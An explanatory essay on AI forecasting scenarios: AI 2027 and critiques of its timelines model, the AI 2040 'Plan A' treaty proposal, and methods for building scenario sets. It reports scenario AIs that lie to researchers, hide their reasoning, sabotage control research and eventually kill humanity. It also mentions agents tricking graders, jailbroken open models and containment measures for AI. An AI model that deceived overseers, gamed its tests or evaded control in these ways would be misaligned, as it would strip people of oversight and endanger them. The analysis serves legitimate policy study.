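| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems quickly but is bad at even simple long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Designs and runs experiments almost as well as the top human experts | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any human, faster and more cheaply | 4 |

OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. They make algorithmic progress only four times faster, because coding is just one part of research, more of it brings diminishing returns, and Agent-3 is still weak at deciding which experiments are worth running. A critic can dispute the figure of four much more easily than a general claim that AI will "accelerate research".

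China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and its best company, DeepCent, is around six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government brings its researchers together and steals Agent-2 in February 2027. This keeps China close enough to frighten the Americans for the rest of the story.

Earlier systems wrote out their reasoning in English, which researchers could read. Agent-3 instead passes itself long lists of numbers, called "neuralese", which people have trouble interpreting. As training continues, researchers catch it lying less often, but they can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. AI 2027 says that if AI systems were still reasoning openly in English at this stage, people would notice problems more easily and the story would be considerably more hopeful. Readers could easily miss an assumption like that in an abstract argument.

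Over the rest of 2027, AI systems improve their successors faster and faster until they reach superintelligence. They also develop goals of their own. OpenBrain's staff notice warning signs, including evidence that the AI seems to be sabotaging research into how to control it. The company carries on at first, so somebody resigns and leaks a memo about the warnings to the *New York Times*. China is only a few months behind when a committee of government officials and company representatives votes on whether to keep racing or slow down.

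The committee's vote decides which ending follows:

- In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues. Its AI builds successors that share the AI's own goals, and governments and companies hand over more and more decisions because refusing would mean falling behind a rival. Robots build more robots throughout 2028. The United States and China agree to a treaty that their AI systems will enforce, without realising that neither system is on their side. In 2030, once the AI no longer needs people, it kills almost everyone with an engineered disease.
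- In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain pauses briefly and switches to a safer way of building AI. Most other events are similar, including a treaty with China, whose AI still has goals of its own. But the American AI does what its makers intended. They had only a few months to test it and couldn't be sure of this beforehand.

### Why there are two endings

The team wrote the race ending first and considered it more likely. It then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Lifland told Filan that the team wanted to know what success would look like and which decisions would separate it from failure. He said the team also worried that a single ending would make it seem more certain than it was, and hoped that two endings would appeal to more readers.

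The authors tried for some time to write a version of the second ending in which people could pause for longer, in case two or three months weren't enough to make AI safe. They couldn't make it realistic, because they found it very hard to explain why rival governments would wait. The published slowdown therefore depends on luck, and Lifland said that all the authors would agree that the people in it could not be very confident of success. This failure is good evidence that writing a story exposes gaps, but weaker evidence that a longer pause is impossible, since other authors might find a way that this team missed. The AI Futures Project has since published its own recommended path, *AI 2040*.

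The team said in 2025 that its aim was accuracy and that neither ending was a recommendation. It did not choose the most likely event at every step of its "best guess", and Lifland explained why doing so would be a mistake. If something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the likelier option will never include it, although the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52 percent (1 − 0.97^24). The team tried to avoid a story that was too normal, and Lifland thinks it should probably have included more surprises.

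The authors also included some details they considered unlikely. For example, they had to give the AI specific goals, and they chose the kind that would be useful for almost any purpose, such as gaining power. Lifland remembered giving that outcome perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance. The authors had tried harder to choose the most likely answer on the larger questions of timing, AI's loyalty and government involvement.

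### The most likely year and the median year

The year in the title has caused more confusion than any other detail. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI to arrive (the mode). Their median, the year by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, was later.

The most likely year and the median year differ when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 12 percent in 2029, with the rest spread over the following decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, because that is when the cumulative probability passes 50 percent.

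When the team began writing, 2027 was also roughly Kokotajlo's median. His median had moved later by the time of publication, and Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030. The team kept the 2027 date because moving the whole story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work, and they still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

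They explained this in a footnote, then added a more prominent note to the website in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings". The misunderstanding was predictable, because a reader who sees a single year in the title and the words "best guess" in the introduction will naturally assume the authors expect AGI in that year.

AI 2027 describes its chapters up to the end of 2026 as substantially better grounded than the rest, because they mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI in the story starts to affect the speed of its own development. AI 2027 says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster.

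### How far the models drove the story

The website surrounds the story with charts and long technical supplements. The authors built some of the forecasting models first and then wrote the story around the results, but Lifland told Filan that the order varied from one supplement to another.

The compute forecast came first, and the team copied its numbers straight into the story. The numbers were easy to adjust later because small changes didn't affect the plot. The team didn't know what goals to give the AI, so they began the AI goals forecast as a list of hypotheses and put the most likely one into the story.

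The team finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts later, when changing the date or speed of events would have meant rewriting much of the story. The takeoff forecast did influence how far apart the team placed some milestones, such as automated coding and automated research. Otherwise, Lifland said, the two forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's judgement. He thought AI was already very good at most things other than long tasks with many steps, and that companies mainly needed to train it to do those.

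The timelines model therefore served more to check the date than to produce it. If the model had made 2027 look absurd, the authors would have had a reason to rewrite the story. But such a check is useful only if the date could have failed it, and the most detailed criticism of the model was mainly about whether it could have.

### The timelines model and its critics

The simpler of the team's two methods starts from research by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a system's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. The team's model uses an 80 percent success rate and starts with a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025, which at first doubles every 4.5 months. Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic, who helped with the forecast, put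 it at about six weeks.

The result depends heavily on whether the doubling time stays the same. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years of 2,000 hours each takes a little over 16 doublings, or about six years at 4.5 months per doubling. The authors gave a 40 to 45 percent probability to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. On that curve, the same doublings take about three years.

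titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected to this curve above all. titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist who read the model's code and found that the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a limited period:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting point. Even if it began at a nanosecond and a superhuman coder required a horizon of a trillion years, the curve would reach that requirement before the end of 2029. When one reader ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. The check isn't very demanding if such an absurd starting point barely changes the most likely date.

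titotal accepted that a curve like this might be a reasonable approximation for a short period, but wanted evidence for it and found little. The authors had chosen the figure of 10 percent without explaining why, and the original simulations never varied it. The critique also shows how little the data can settle. titotal fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points, and both matched them closely. By 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

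There were other problems:

- The model assumes that AI is already speeding up research slightly, and that this effect grows. When titotal ran the calculation backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about 66 percent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was between 3 and 30 percent.
- A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model. Lifland checked it against real simulations and agreed that it wasn't representative. The team replaced the graph on the website in December 2025.
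- The second and more complicated method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The authors fitted a curve to the scores to estimate when AI would match the best humans, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. titotal called this a falsehood at first, then withdrew the word because the dates did appear in the write-up.

Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded much of the criticism and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Their reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, attributes the backwards calculation largely to a bug in the code. Fixing the mistakes titotal found made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. With all the corrections and improvements, Lifland's median in the time-horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the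 end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

They kept the superexponential curve and now think they should have given it more than 45 percent. One argument is that an AI system better than people at everything would be better at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such a system can exist, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. The other argument is that long tasks depend mostly on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. Somebody who can manage a thousand-year project probably needs to learn little more to manage a two-thousand-year one.

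titotal finds the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable. The authors' original write-up had its own doubts about it, because METR counts how often a system succeeds and not whether it beats a person, and the success rate could keep falling as tasks get longer. But even if the argument is right, it only shows that growth must speed up eventually. It doesn't show that the speed-up has already begun or that each doubling should take 10 percent less time, and the date of 2027 depended on both.

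The two sides also disagree about whether a weak model is useful. titotal argues that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without strong theory or evidence behind it. Lifland replies that they can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who goes to law school, for example, is betting several years on AGI not arriving too soon, even if they never think about it. He thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models* takes a similar position but accepts much of the critique. Its author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to roughly zero when trying out the code. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that titotal sometimes goes too far in demanding that every calculation match past data.

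Lifland is right that people have to guess. The critique is strongest on how much confidence the supplements gave readers who never looked at the code. A 30 percent chance within three years would still be a good reason to prepare, and the authors could have defended that estimate without a graph that suggested more precision than they had.

titotal also answered the team's call for rival stories with a scenario called "Slopworld". The authors praised it and recommended it to their readers, but pointed out that titotal had specifically said it was not a forecast.

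## Writing a path the authors recommend

One complaint about *AI 2027* was that it offered two endings and no advice. On 9 July 2026, the same team, the AI Futures Project, released its next scenario, *AI 2040*. This one is normative and describes what the team wants governments to do, which it calls Plan A. In Plan A, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

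### Why write a plan as a story

The authors argue for a test they call "scenario scrutiny", in which somebody who favours a policy has to write a detailed, believable story where it succeeds. They think most AI policy proposals would fail, because the writer would either get stuck or discover side effects that the policy's supporters hadn't mentioned. For instance, somebody who wants to ban large data centres has to write the part where another country builds them instead.

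Few people run this test, because it might make their own policy look bad, and running it on a rival's policy is a lot of work for little gain. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) says that nobody has publicly worked through a competing plan in nearly as much depth. Other plans stay abstract so that they can fit many futures, which also hides their drawbacks. The team had run into this difficulty when it couldn't write a realistic long pause for *AI 2027*.

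A finished plan may also be useful in an emergency. Kokotajlo expects a US president to panic about AI eventually, and hopes people will already be discussing ideas like Plan A by then, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian report on his interview with the *Washington Post*. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the text but isn't listed as an author, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that Kokotajlo told him the plan should also serve as a minimum standard. When politicians propose something about AI, voters can ask where it leads and whether that is at least as good as Plan A.

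Scenario scrutiny is only as strict as the person who writes the story, and here the plan's advocates wrote it. They asked critics to compare the plan with other real plans and say where it fails.

### How it differs from a forecast and from backcasting

The authors call Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They don't expect governments to adopt it, but they predict what would happen if governments did. Alexander explains that they stipulated that the United States makes only good decisions, while everybody else behaves as they naturally would, including by trying to thwart America when that suits them.

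*AI 2027*, by contrast, tried to predict the American government's choices along with everything else. Backcasting would start with the good world of 2040, whereas *Plan A* starts from the present and in principle sets only what the United States does. China can sign a treaty in the scenario only if it has a reason to.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts of the scenario, complained in his essay *Selective Optimism* that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. When voters in the story approve a generous payment to every citizen, for example, the authors might be recommending it, predicting it, or just using it for the plot. Larsen answered by pointing to a supplement that separates the goals from the parts included for realism.

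In their launch post for *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the plan "plausible enough to aim for", which is a low bar. According to a column by Timewell, a Japanese company, they put the odds at 3 to 15 percent for Plan A and 25 to 50 percent for a continued race. Greenblatt agrees that the plan is unlikely to happen but thinks it is worth pushing for, partly because a half-finished version would still help. His argument assumes that a failed attempt would leave the world no worse off than no attempt, which some critics doubt.

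### The future without a deal

The authors think AI companies will probably build AI that is smarter than people within one to ten years. They picked 2030 for the story because it needed a date. They assume that the winning company will have only a small lead and won't slow down on its own, and that people will lose control of AI if the race continues. Members of the team put the chance that AI with the wrong goals causes human extinction at 10 to 30 percent, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra* (2026).

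Kokotajlo once asked an audience of about a hundred people, some 40 percent of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead the first company to automate its research would be, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, or one month. A show of hands at a talk is weak evidence, but one month is very little time to make superintelligence safe, which explains why the authors turned to governments.

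They also worry that if a company succeeded in building superintelligence that obeyed it, a handful of people, or one person, would control the only such system in the world for some months.

The scenario compares Plan A with four other courses that the United States could take:

- Plan B is to sabotage China's AI projects and use the time gained to be more careful.
- Plan C is to stay ahead of China and then spend the lead on safety, roughly as in the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*.
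- Plan D is to race to superintelligence.
- Plan S is to shut down all work on more capable AI, for at least a few years.

### How the deal works

AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the United States proposes joint rules to China, and China accepts. The authors argue that an enforced tie would suit Chinese leaders, who would share America's fears about fast-moving AI and know they were losing the race.

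Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both are trying to cheat. It relies on controlling chips, in three steps:

1. The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips. Few companies can design or make them, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Factories may sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides check that they do.
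2. They find the chips that already exist. Most are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5 percent.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites". Each country sends auditors to the other's sites, where monitoring equipment shows what the chips are doing.

The monitoring equipment isn't ready, though Alexander thinks it could be within one or two years. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia chips, but the firm has an obvious interest in the idea. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also finds workable ways to verify agreements about AI, but he warns that some activities would be much harder to check, especially AI in weapons and other mobile devices. Plan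 A mostly avoids that problem by monitoring large data centres.

The missing 1.5 percent is more troublesome. The authors assume that China hides that share of its chips and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can, and they calculate that it would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Such calculations rest on Larsen's estimate that with a tenth of the computing power, the final burst of self-improvement would take about six times as long, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relationship held down to 1.5 percent, a one-year burst would take about 26 years, or about 10 at the pessimistic end of the range. Larsen admits that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain.

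The other half of the deal is openness. Companies have to publish all their AI research, so dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders and no company can pull ahead in secret. They also have to let the public use advanced models they now keep for internal testing. "We predict that companies won't like this," Kokotajlo told the *Washington Post*. Publishing everything would also help anyone running a secret project, so finding the missing chips becomes more important. As a last resort, the plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", a form of deterrence.

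### From the deal to 2040

Alexander lists several reasons for not stopping AI development. Treaties don't last. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and the last US-Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons expired in 2026. A hidden project would eventually catch up. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a university might one day train an AI system that once needed a data centre the size of a city. The two countries therefore go as fast as they think is safe.

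| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal |
| January 2030 | Companies start building more capable AI again, once the governments are confident that nobody can steal it |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same pace |
| 2033 | Americans start to receive a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 a year |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at about the level of the most brilliant humans |
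| 2040 | Governments give AI the final say over a few critical powers, and superintelligence follows |

During the pause, billions of copies of these AI systems work on how to make superintelligence safe. Guarded data centres confine them, so people don't have to trust them completely, though nobody claims that the precautions would hold a superintelligence. The network connections are so slow that copying a system out would take decades, guards search visitors for storage devices, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch for anything suspicious. The systems also reason in a form that people can read, which *AI 2027* identified as a major source of hope.

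According to a footnote in the scenario, world output reaches about 200 times its starting level by the end of the 2030s, which works out at about 70 percent growth a year. By the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans have paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo. The dividend rises from $25,000 to $1.6 million in two years, after adjusting for falling prices. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls these projections too optimistic but says that the plan would survive much slower growth. That seems right for the treaty, although other countries join partly for a share of the wealth and might be less interested if that share were smaller.

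Around 2040, once researchers are very sure that AI systems want what people want, governments hand over what the authors call the "sovereignty layer". Presidents and party leaders still run their countries from day to day, but AI can block a coup or an unprovoked nuclear attack. In the story, AI then moves on to superintelligence almost at once, which Alexander says is only "for narrative flow". By then the dangers of delay would be much smaller, and if the AI systems wanted to wait until 2100, people should let them. The year in the title is therefore not a deadline, but readers could easily misunderstand it, as they did with *AI 2027*.

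### Would the two countries agree?

Many critics thought they wouldn't. A columnist in Semafor's *View* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo replied that the team was aiming for careful analysis, not persuasion, and hoped that "more savvy people" would turn it into something inspiring.

Friedman's more serious argument, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that inspections can show whether a country is keeping a deal but can't make it want one. *AI 2040* suggests that Chinese leaders don't yet appreciate superintelligence and will change their minds once they do. Friedman thinks they might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI of their own to stronger AI they have to share with foreign inspectors, especially if sharing it loosened the Communist Party's control.

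Another critic, Yishan, argued that China might accept equality with the United States but never a permanent second place. Whether Plan A offers equality depends on what people measure. Both countries would have the same limit on AI capability. But *AI 2027* gave China only a small share of the world's AI computing power, and a country with more chips can run many more copies of the same system. The scenario does rebalance some things, such as each country's share of robots. Mowshowitz thinks that if Yishan is right, there is probably no deal both sides would accept.

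His main answer is that politics can change quickly. In January 2020, hardly anyone would have predicted months of lockdown or the unemployment benefits that Donald Trump's government later paid. The pandemic is good evidence that frightened governments will do drastic things at home, but much weaker evidence that two rivals would open their most valuable laboratories to each other.

The American side of the deal, which the authors assume, is doubtful too. Csaba Tóth, a reader who admired the scenario, commented on the launch post that most politicians see AI and China as separate problems. He asked why a president facing angry voters wouldn't take over the AI companies instead, which would be simpler to explain than a treaty and has legal precedents.

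Some who agree that powerful AI is close want a different path from Plan A. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two scenarios for 2028 to argue that the United States should stay ahead in AI by restricting China's access to chips. Plan A would instead require American companies to publish the research that helps keep them ahead.

### Would a slowdown be a good thing?

Many critics' opinion of Plan A depends on whether they think superintelligence is coming at all. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he didn't know where to start. The technology writer Ramez Naam expects diminishing returns to prevent AI from rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz accepts that anyone who believes this should oppose Plan A, since it would impose large costs to prevent something that wasn't going to happen.

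Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure who is right. He suggested that both sides agree now on a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent, and seriously consider a slowdown if enough of them appear by a certain date. People who expect no disaster could sign because they think the agreement would never take effect. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would keep the promise, because people have already carried on after several events that they once called red lines.

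Naam also thinks that Plan A is a "recipe for authoritarianism", despite its authors' intentions, and that it violates the spirit of the constitutional protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. Others called it a "global panopticon". Alexander's reply on Astral Codex Ten, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, explains that the rules exist so that the United States and China know where the chips are and neither can cheat. That is a good answer for the first few years, when the rules mainly affect a few manufacturers and very large data centres. But Naam's objection becomes stronger the longer the deal has to last, because the plan later confines AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties monitor, and Alexander concedes that once small computers can train dangerous AI, stopping everyone might take measures that look authoritarian.

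The economist Maxwell Tabarrok asked what anyone could have learned about making today's AI safe if companies had paused in 2023. Larsen replied that the team recommends moving quickly to AI as capable as top human experts and pausing only then. Tabarrok pointed out that the plan's first recommendation is still to "buy time". The plan does add ten years, but AI researchers that didn't exist in 2023 would be available for most of them, so his example doesn't show that the time would be wasted.

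Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the opposite worry. He called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he expects people and AI systems working together on safety to settle on wrong answers and proceed anyway. He hopes that attempting it would produce enough alarming evidence to persuade leaders to switch to Plan S. One participant in the online discussion *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* wanted campaigners to go straight to Plan S because public opinion was already moving that way. The usual reply is that no ban can last forever, and the world would face the same choice again when it ended.

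Tom Davidson, whose model of AI speeding up its own development came up earlier, thinks a failed Plan A could be worse than none. Under the plan, the world would keep building chips throughout the 2030s, but the rules would stop companies from using them to speed up AI research. He calls these chips "dry tinder" because companies could switch all of them to the race at once if the deal collapsed. His argument challenges the idea that the plan is worth trying even if it probably fails. In response, Larsen suggested a version that limits the number of chips rather than their use, which he said would also be easier to enforce.

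The deal also leaves out how its members would make decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* praises the openness but objects that the plan details how governments would see what everyone is doing and says little about how they would settle disagreements over it. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He thought openness and deterrence would improve things significantly even if governments had to work out the rest as they went. He may be right, but the plan requires two rivals to agree repeatedly on how capable AI may become, and the story would have been a good place to show them disagreeing.

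### Plan A and the events of autumn 2026

Within three months of publication, the United States and China agreed to hold regular discussions and set up a channel for AI incidents, Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement used a different name, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune (September 2026) in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The announcement came more than three years before the end of 2029, so it is early by the plan's calendar. But a dialogue doesn't limit anyone's AI or let inspectors into a data centre, which are the parts of the plan that critics consider impossible.

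On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Buteau, in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, had described the scenario's central claim as a call for a treaty on computing power instead of voluntary promises by AI companies. By that standard, the accord is the kind of arrangement the authors wanted to replace, though outside auditors could gain experience that a treaty would need.

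Independent checking is still weak. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that California lawmakers passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Stan also reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI processing METR used to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. In November, NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) described a federal testing centre that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports.

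These weaknesses matter more because Kokotajlo has changed the order of his plan. In a podcast interview recorded in late July, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce, he favoured regulating AI in the United States first and then inviting China to match the rules. Larsen lists a similar "domestic-first" version among the plans that might compete with Plan A. This version could start without China's agreement, but the United States would need inspectors whom its own companies couldn't ignore, and China would have to believe their findings.

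## Comparing several contrasting futures

*AI 2040* describes what might happen if the United States and China made a particular deal. Its authors think the deal probably won't happen, so an official who likes it still has to prepare for a world without it. Planners in that position often use a scenario set, which describes several different futures. They test a policy in each future to see where it would fail and what they would have to change.

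### The case for several futures

Any single detailed story about AGI will probably turn out wrong, even if it is more likely than any other. Preparations for one story can also fail when the story is nearly right. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pandemic influenza, which topped the British government's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread, and the flu plans hadn't allowed for that.

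Better forecasts would make a scenario set less necessary, but Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, thinks neither AI experts nor forecasters can supply them. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters on Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, although they did better on a different set of AI questions. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked experts and people with excellent forecasting records to debate the risk of human extinction, and after months the two groups still disagreed about AI. A scenario set lets people who disagree work on one plan, since each side only has to accept that the other's future is possible.

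Comparing several futures can also show that a choice depends on something its supporters hadn't considered. Many people who worry about AI safety would rather have AGI in twenty years than in five. But Convergence Analysis observes that if making AI safe turned out to be easy, AGI might do more good than harm, and people might prefer it sooner. Plan A's ten-year delay is therefore worth much more in some futures than in others.

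Governments also have a reason to study futures they consider unlikely. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on a workshop with Canadian officials, Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that it would be irresponsible to have no plan if there were even a 5 percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years.

### Two uncertainties, four worlds

The simplest way to build a set is to cross two uncertainties:

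1. Planners choose a question and a date, such as how a medium-sized country should regulate AI up to 2035.
2. They list the forces that could change the answer and set aside the ones they can predict fairly well.
3. From the rest, they pick the two that matter most and that can vary independently of each other.
4. They take an extreme at each end of both uncertainties, which gives four combinations.
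5. They write a history for each combination and try the policy in all four.

Suppose the planners choose the speed of AI progress and the number of leading developers, and want to test a rule that any company training a very large AI system needs a licence.

| | A few developers lead | Many developers are about level |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Inspectors know every company and have time to learn | Inspectors have time but can't visit everyone |
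| **Fast progress** | Inspectors know every company, but their tests go out of date within months | Inspectors can't keep up with the companies or the technology |

The rule works well in only one of the four worlds. The planners might keep it and add a measure that depends less on inspectors, such as better cyberattack protection for hospitals and power stations.

Four worlds are easy to remember and discuss in an afternoon, but the third step is harder than it looks. Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that the first project to automate AI research might suddenly pull far ahead of its competitors. If so, fast progress would reduce the number of leading developers, and the bottom right-hand world, which combines fast progress with many leading developers, might hardly be possible.

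Planners can use more than two values for each uncertainty. Convergence Analysis combines three dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, producing nine scenarios. It estimates that people can reason through four to six uncertainties at most. In their study of European competition law, Hua and Belfield identified uncertainties that gave 486 combinations, and they examined most of the uncertainties one at a time. This was manageable, but it missed any effects that appear only when two uncertainties combine.

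### Morphological analysis with five uncertainties

Morphological analysis, which Haqq-Misra and colleagues used for their thousand-year futures, can handle more uncertainties because planners only have to compare two at a time. Here is an example with five:

| Uncertainty | Three possible values |
|---|---|
| AI progress | Slow, steady, runaway |
| Leading developers | One, a few, many |
| Human control over AI | Reliable, patchy, poor |
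| Public access to the best models | Closed, partial, open |
| Relations between the United States and China | Cooperation, rivalry, war |

Five uncertainties with three possible values each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations, far too many to write up. The planners therefore take two uncertainties at a time and ask whether each combination of their values could be true in the same world. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of values, so the planners have 90 judgements to make.

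Say they reject three of the 90:

- One developer leads and the best models are open, because rivals could simply copy the leader.
- Progress is slow and one developer leads, because the others would have time to catch up.
- Progress is runaway and many developers are level, because the first to automate its research would pull away.

Each rejected pair of values eliminates 27 worlds, since the other three uncertainties can still take any value (3³ = 27). Nine worlds contain both of the first two rejected pairs, so the three pairs together eliminate 27 + 27 + 27 − 9 = 72 worlds and leave 171. The method saves more work as the number of uncertainties grows. Ten uncertainties with three values each have 59,049 combinations but require only 405 judgements about pairs.

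The planners then group similar worlds and choose a few that differ as much as possible. They might end up with these four:

- Progress is slow, many developers share open and reliable AI, and the two powers cooperate.
- Progress is steady, a few developers sell closed and rather unreliable AI, and the two powers are rivals.
- Progress is runaway, one developer keeps its AI closed but can't control it, and the two powers are rivals.
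- Progress is runaway, a few developers keep reliable AI closed, and the two powers cooperate.

The procedure is less objective than it looks. Rejecting the third pair depends on a theory about takeoff, and someone who expects research secrets to leak quickly would keep that pair and its 27 worlds. Comparing pairs also misses contradictions that involve three conditions at once. Finally, the planners choose four of the remaining 171 worlds according to what interests them.

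Software can make the last step more systematic. According to Convergence Analysis, Kilian and colleagues listed 14 uncertainties with a total of 47 possible values, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts about each uncertainty and used a computer to find the four worlds that best matched clusters of answers. The result shows which futures experts have in mind. Doubts about expert forecasts were the original reason for using scenarios, and the result is of limited use to anyone who has those doubts.

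### Five scenarios with ten endings

In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published *The future of AI*, one of the most detailed sets of scenarios about advanced AI. Its staff began with 25 uncertainties and kept nine. They dropped some, such as a public backlash or a Chinese move against Taiwan, because these would mostly have their effect through other uncertainties. They dropped job losses because these would mostly be a result rather than a cause.

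The team turned the remaining nine into yes-or-no questions. Two were about ability: whether AI agents can reliably do ordinary office tasks with more than five steps, and whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Two were about safety: whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse, and whether developers can align AI that is too advanced for people to check. Four covered competition:

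- whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one
- whether any developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors
- whether anyone can download a very powerful model
- whether the American and Chinese governments are running huge rival projects

The last was whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have signed a binding agreement to restrict the most dangerous AI.

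Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The Centre for Future Generations looked for pairs and triplets of answers to discard, then grouped what was left into about ten storylines. After more revision these became five scenarios, each with two endings.

| Scenario | What happens | Two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits and settles into useful but narrow products | AI becomes a cheap everyday tool, or criminals exploit open models |
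| Big AI | A few companies sell capable agents and dominate the market | Digital workers drive growth and leave human ones behind, or companies grow too powerful for governments to challenge |
| Diplomacy | A serious AI incident slows development | Progress continues under strict control, or competition starts up again |
| Arms Race | The United States and China run rival state-backed projects | They go to war, or settle into a long standoff |
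| Take-off | AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence | People lose control, or developers around the world share the lead |

In Plateau, companies run short of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. A fictional company, FrontierAI, bets on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In the first ending, "A Bright Winter", the new system is only slightly better. AI shares collapse, but people keep using the tools they have, and cheap open models keep prices down.

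In the second ending, "Decentralised Mayhem", the bet succeeds. A rival company matches the new system within months and lets anyone download its model. In December 2027 a group of researchers breaks the model's safeguards. Hackers then automate their attacks on shops, delivery networks and town governments, and nobody can recall the model because copies are all over the internet.

European governments in this story like open models because public services can run them without sending sensitive data abroad. Backing open models succeeds in one ending and contributes to a disaster in the other, depending on the result of a training run that the governments couldn't have known in advance. A government that had paid for both open models and stronger cyber defences would have coped better in either ending. The Centre for Future Generations recommends much the same.

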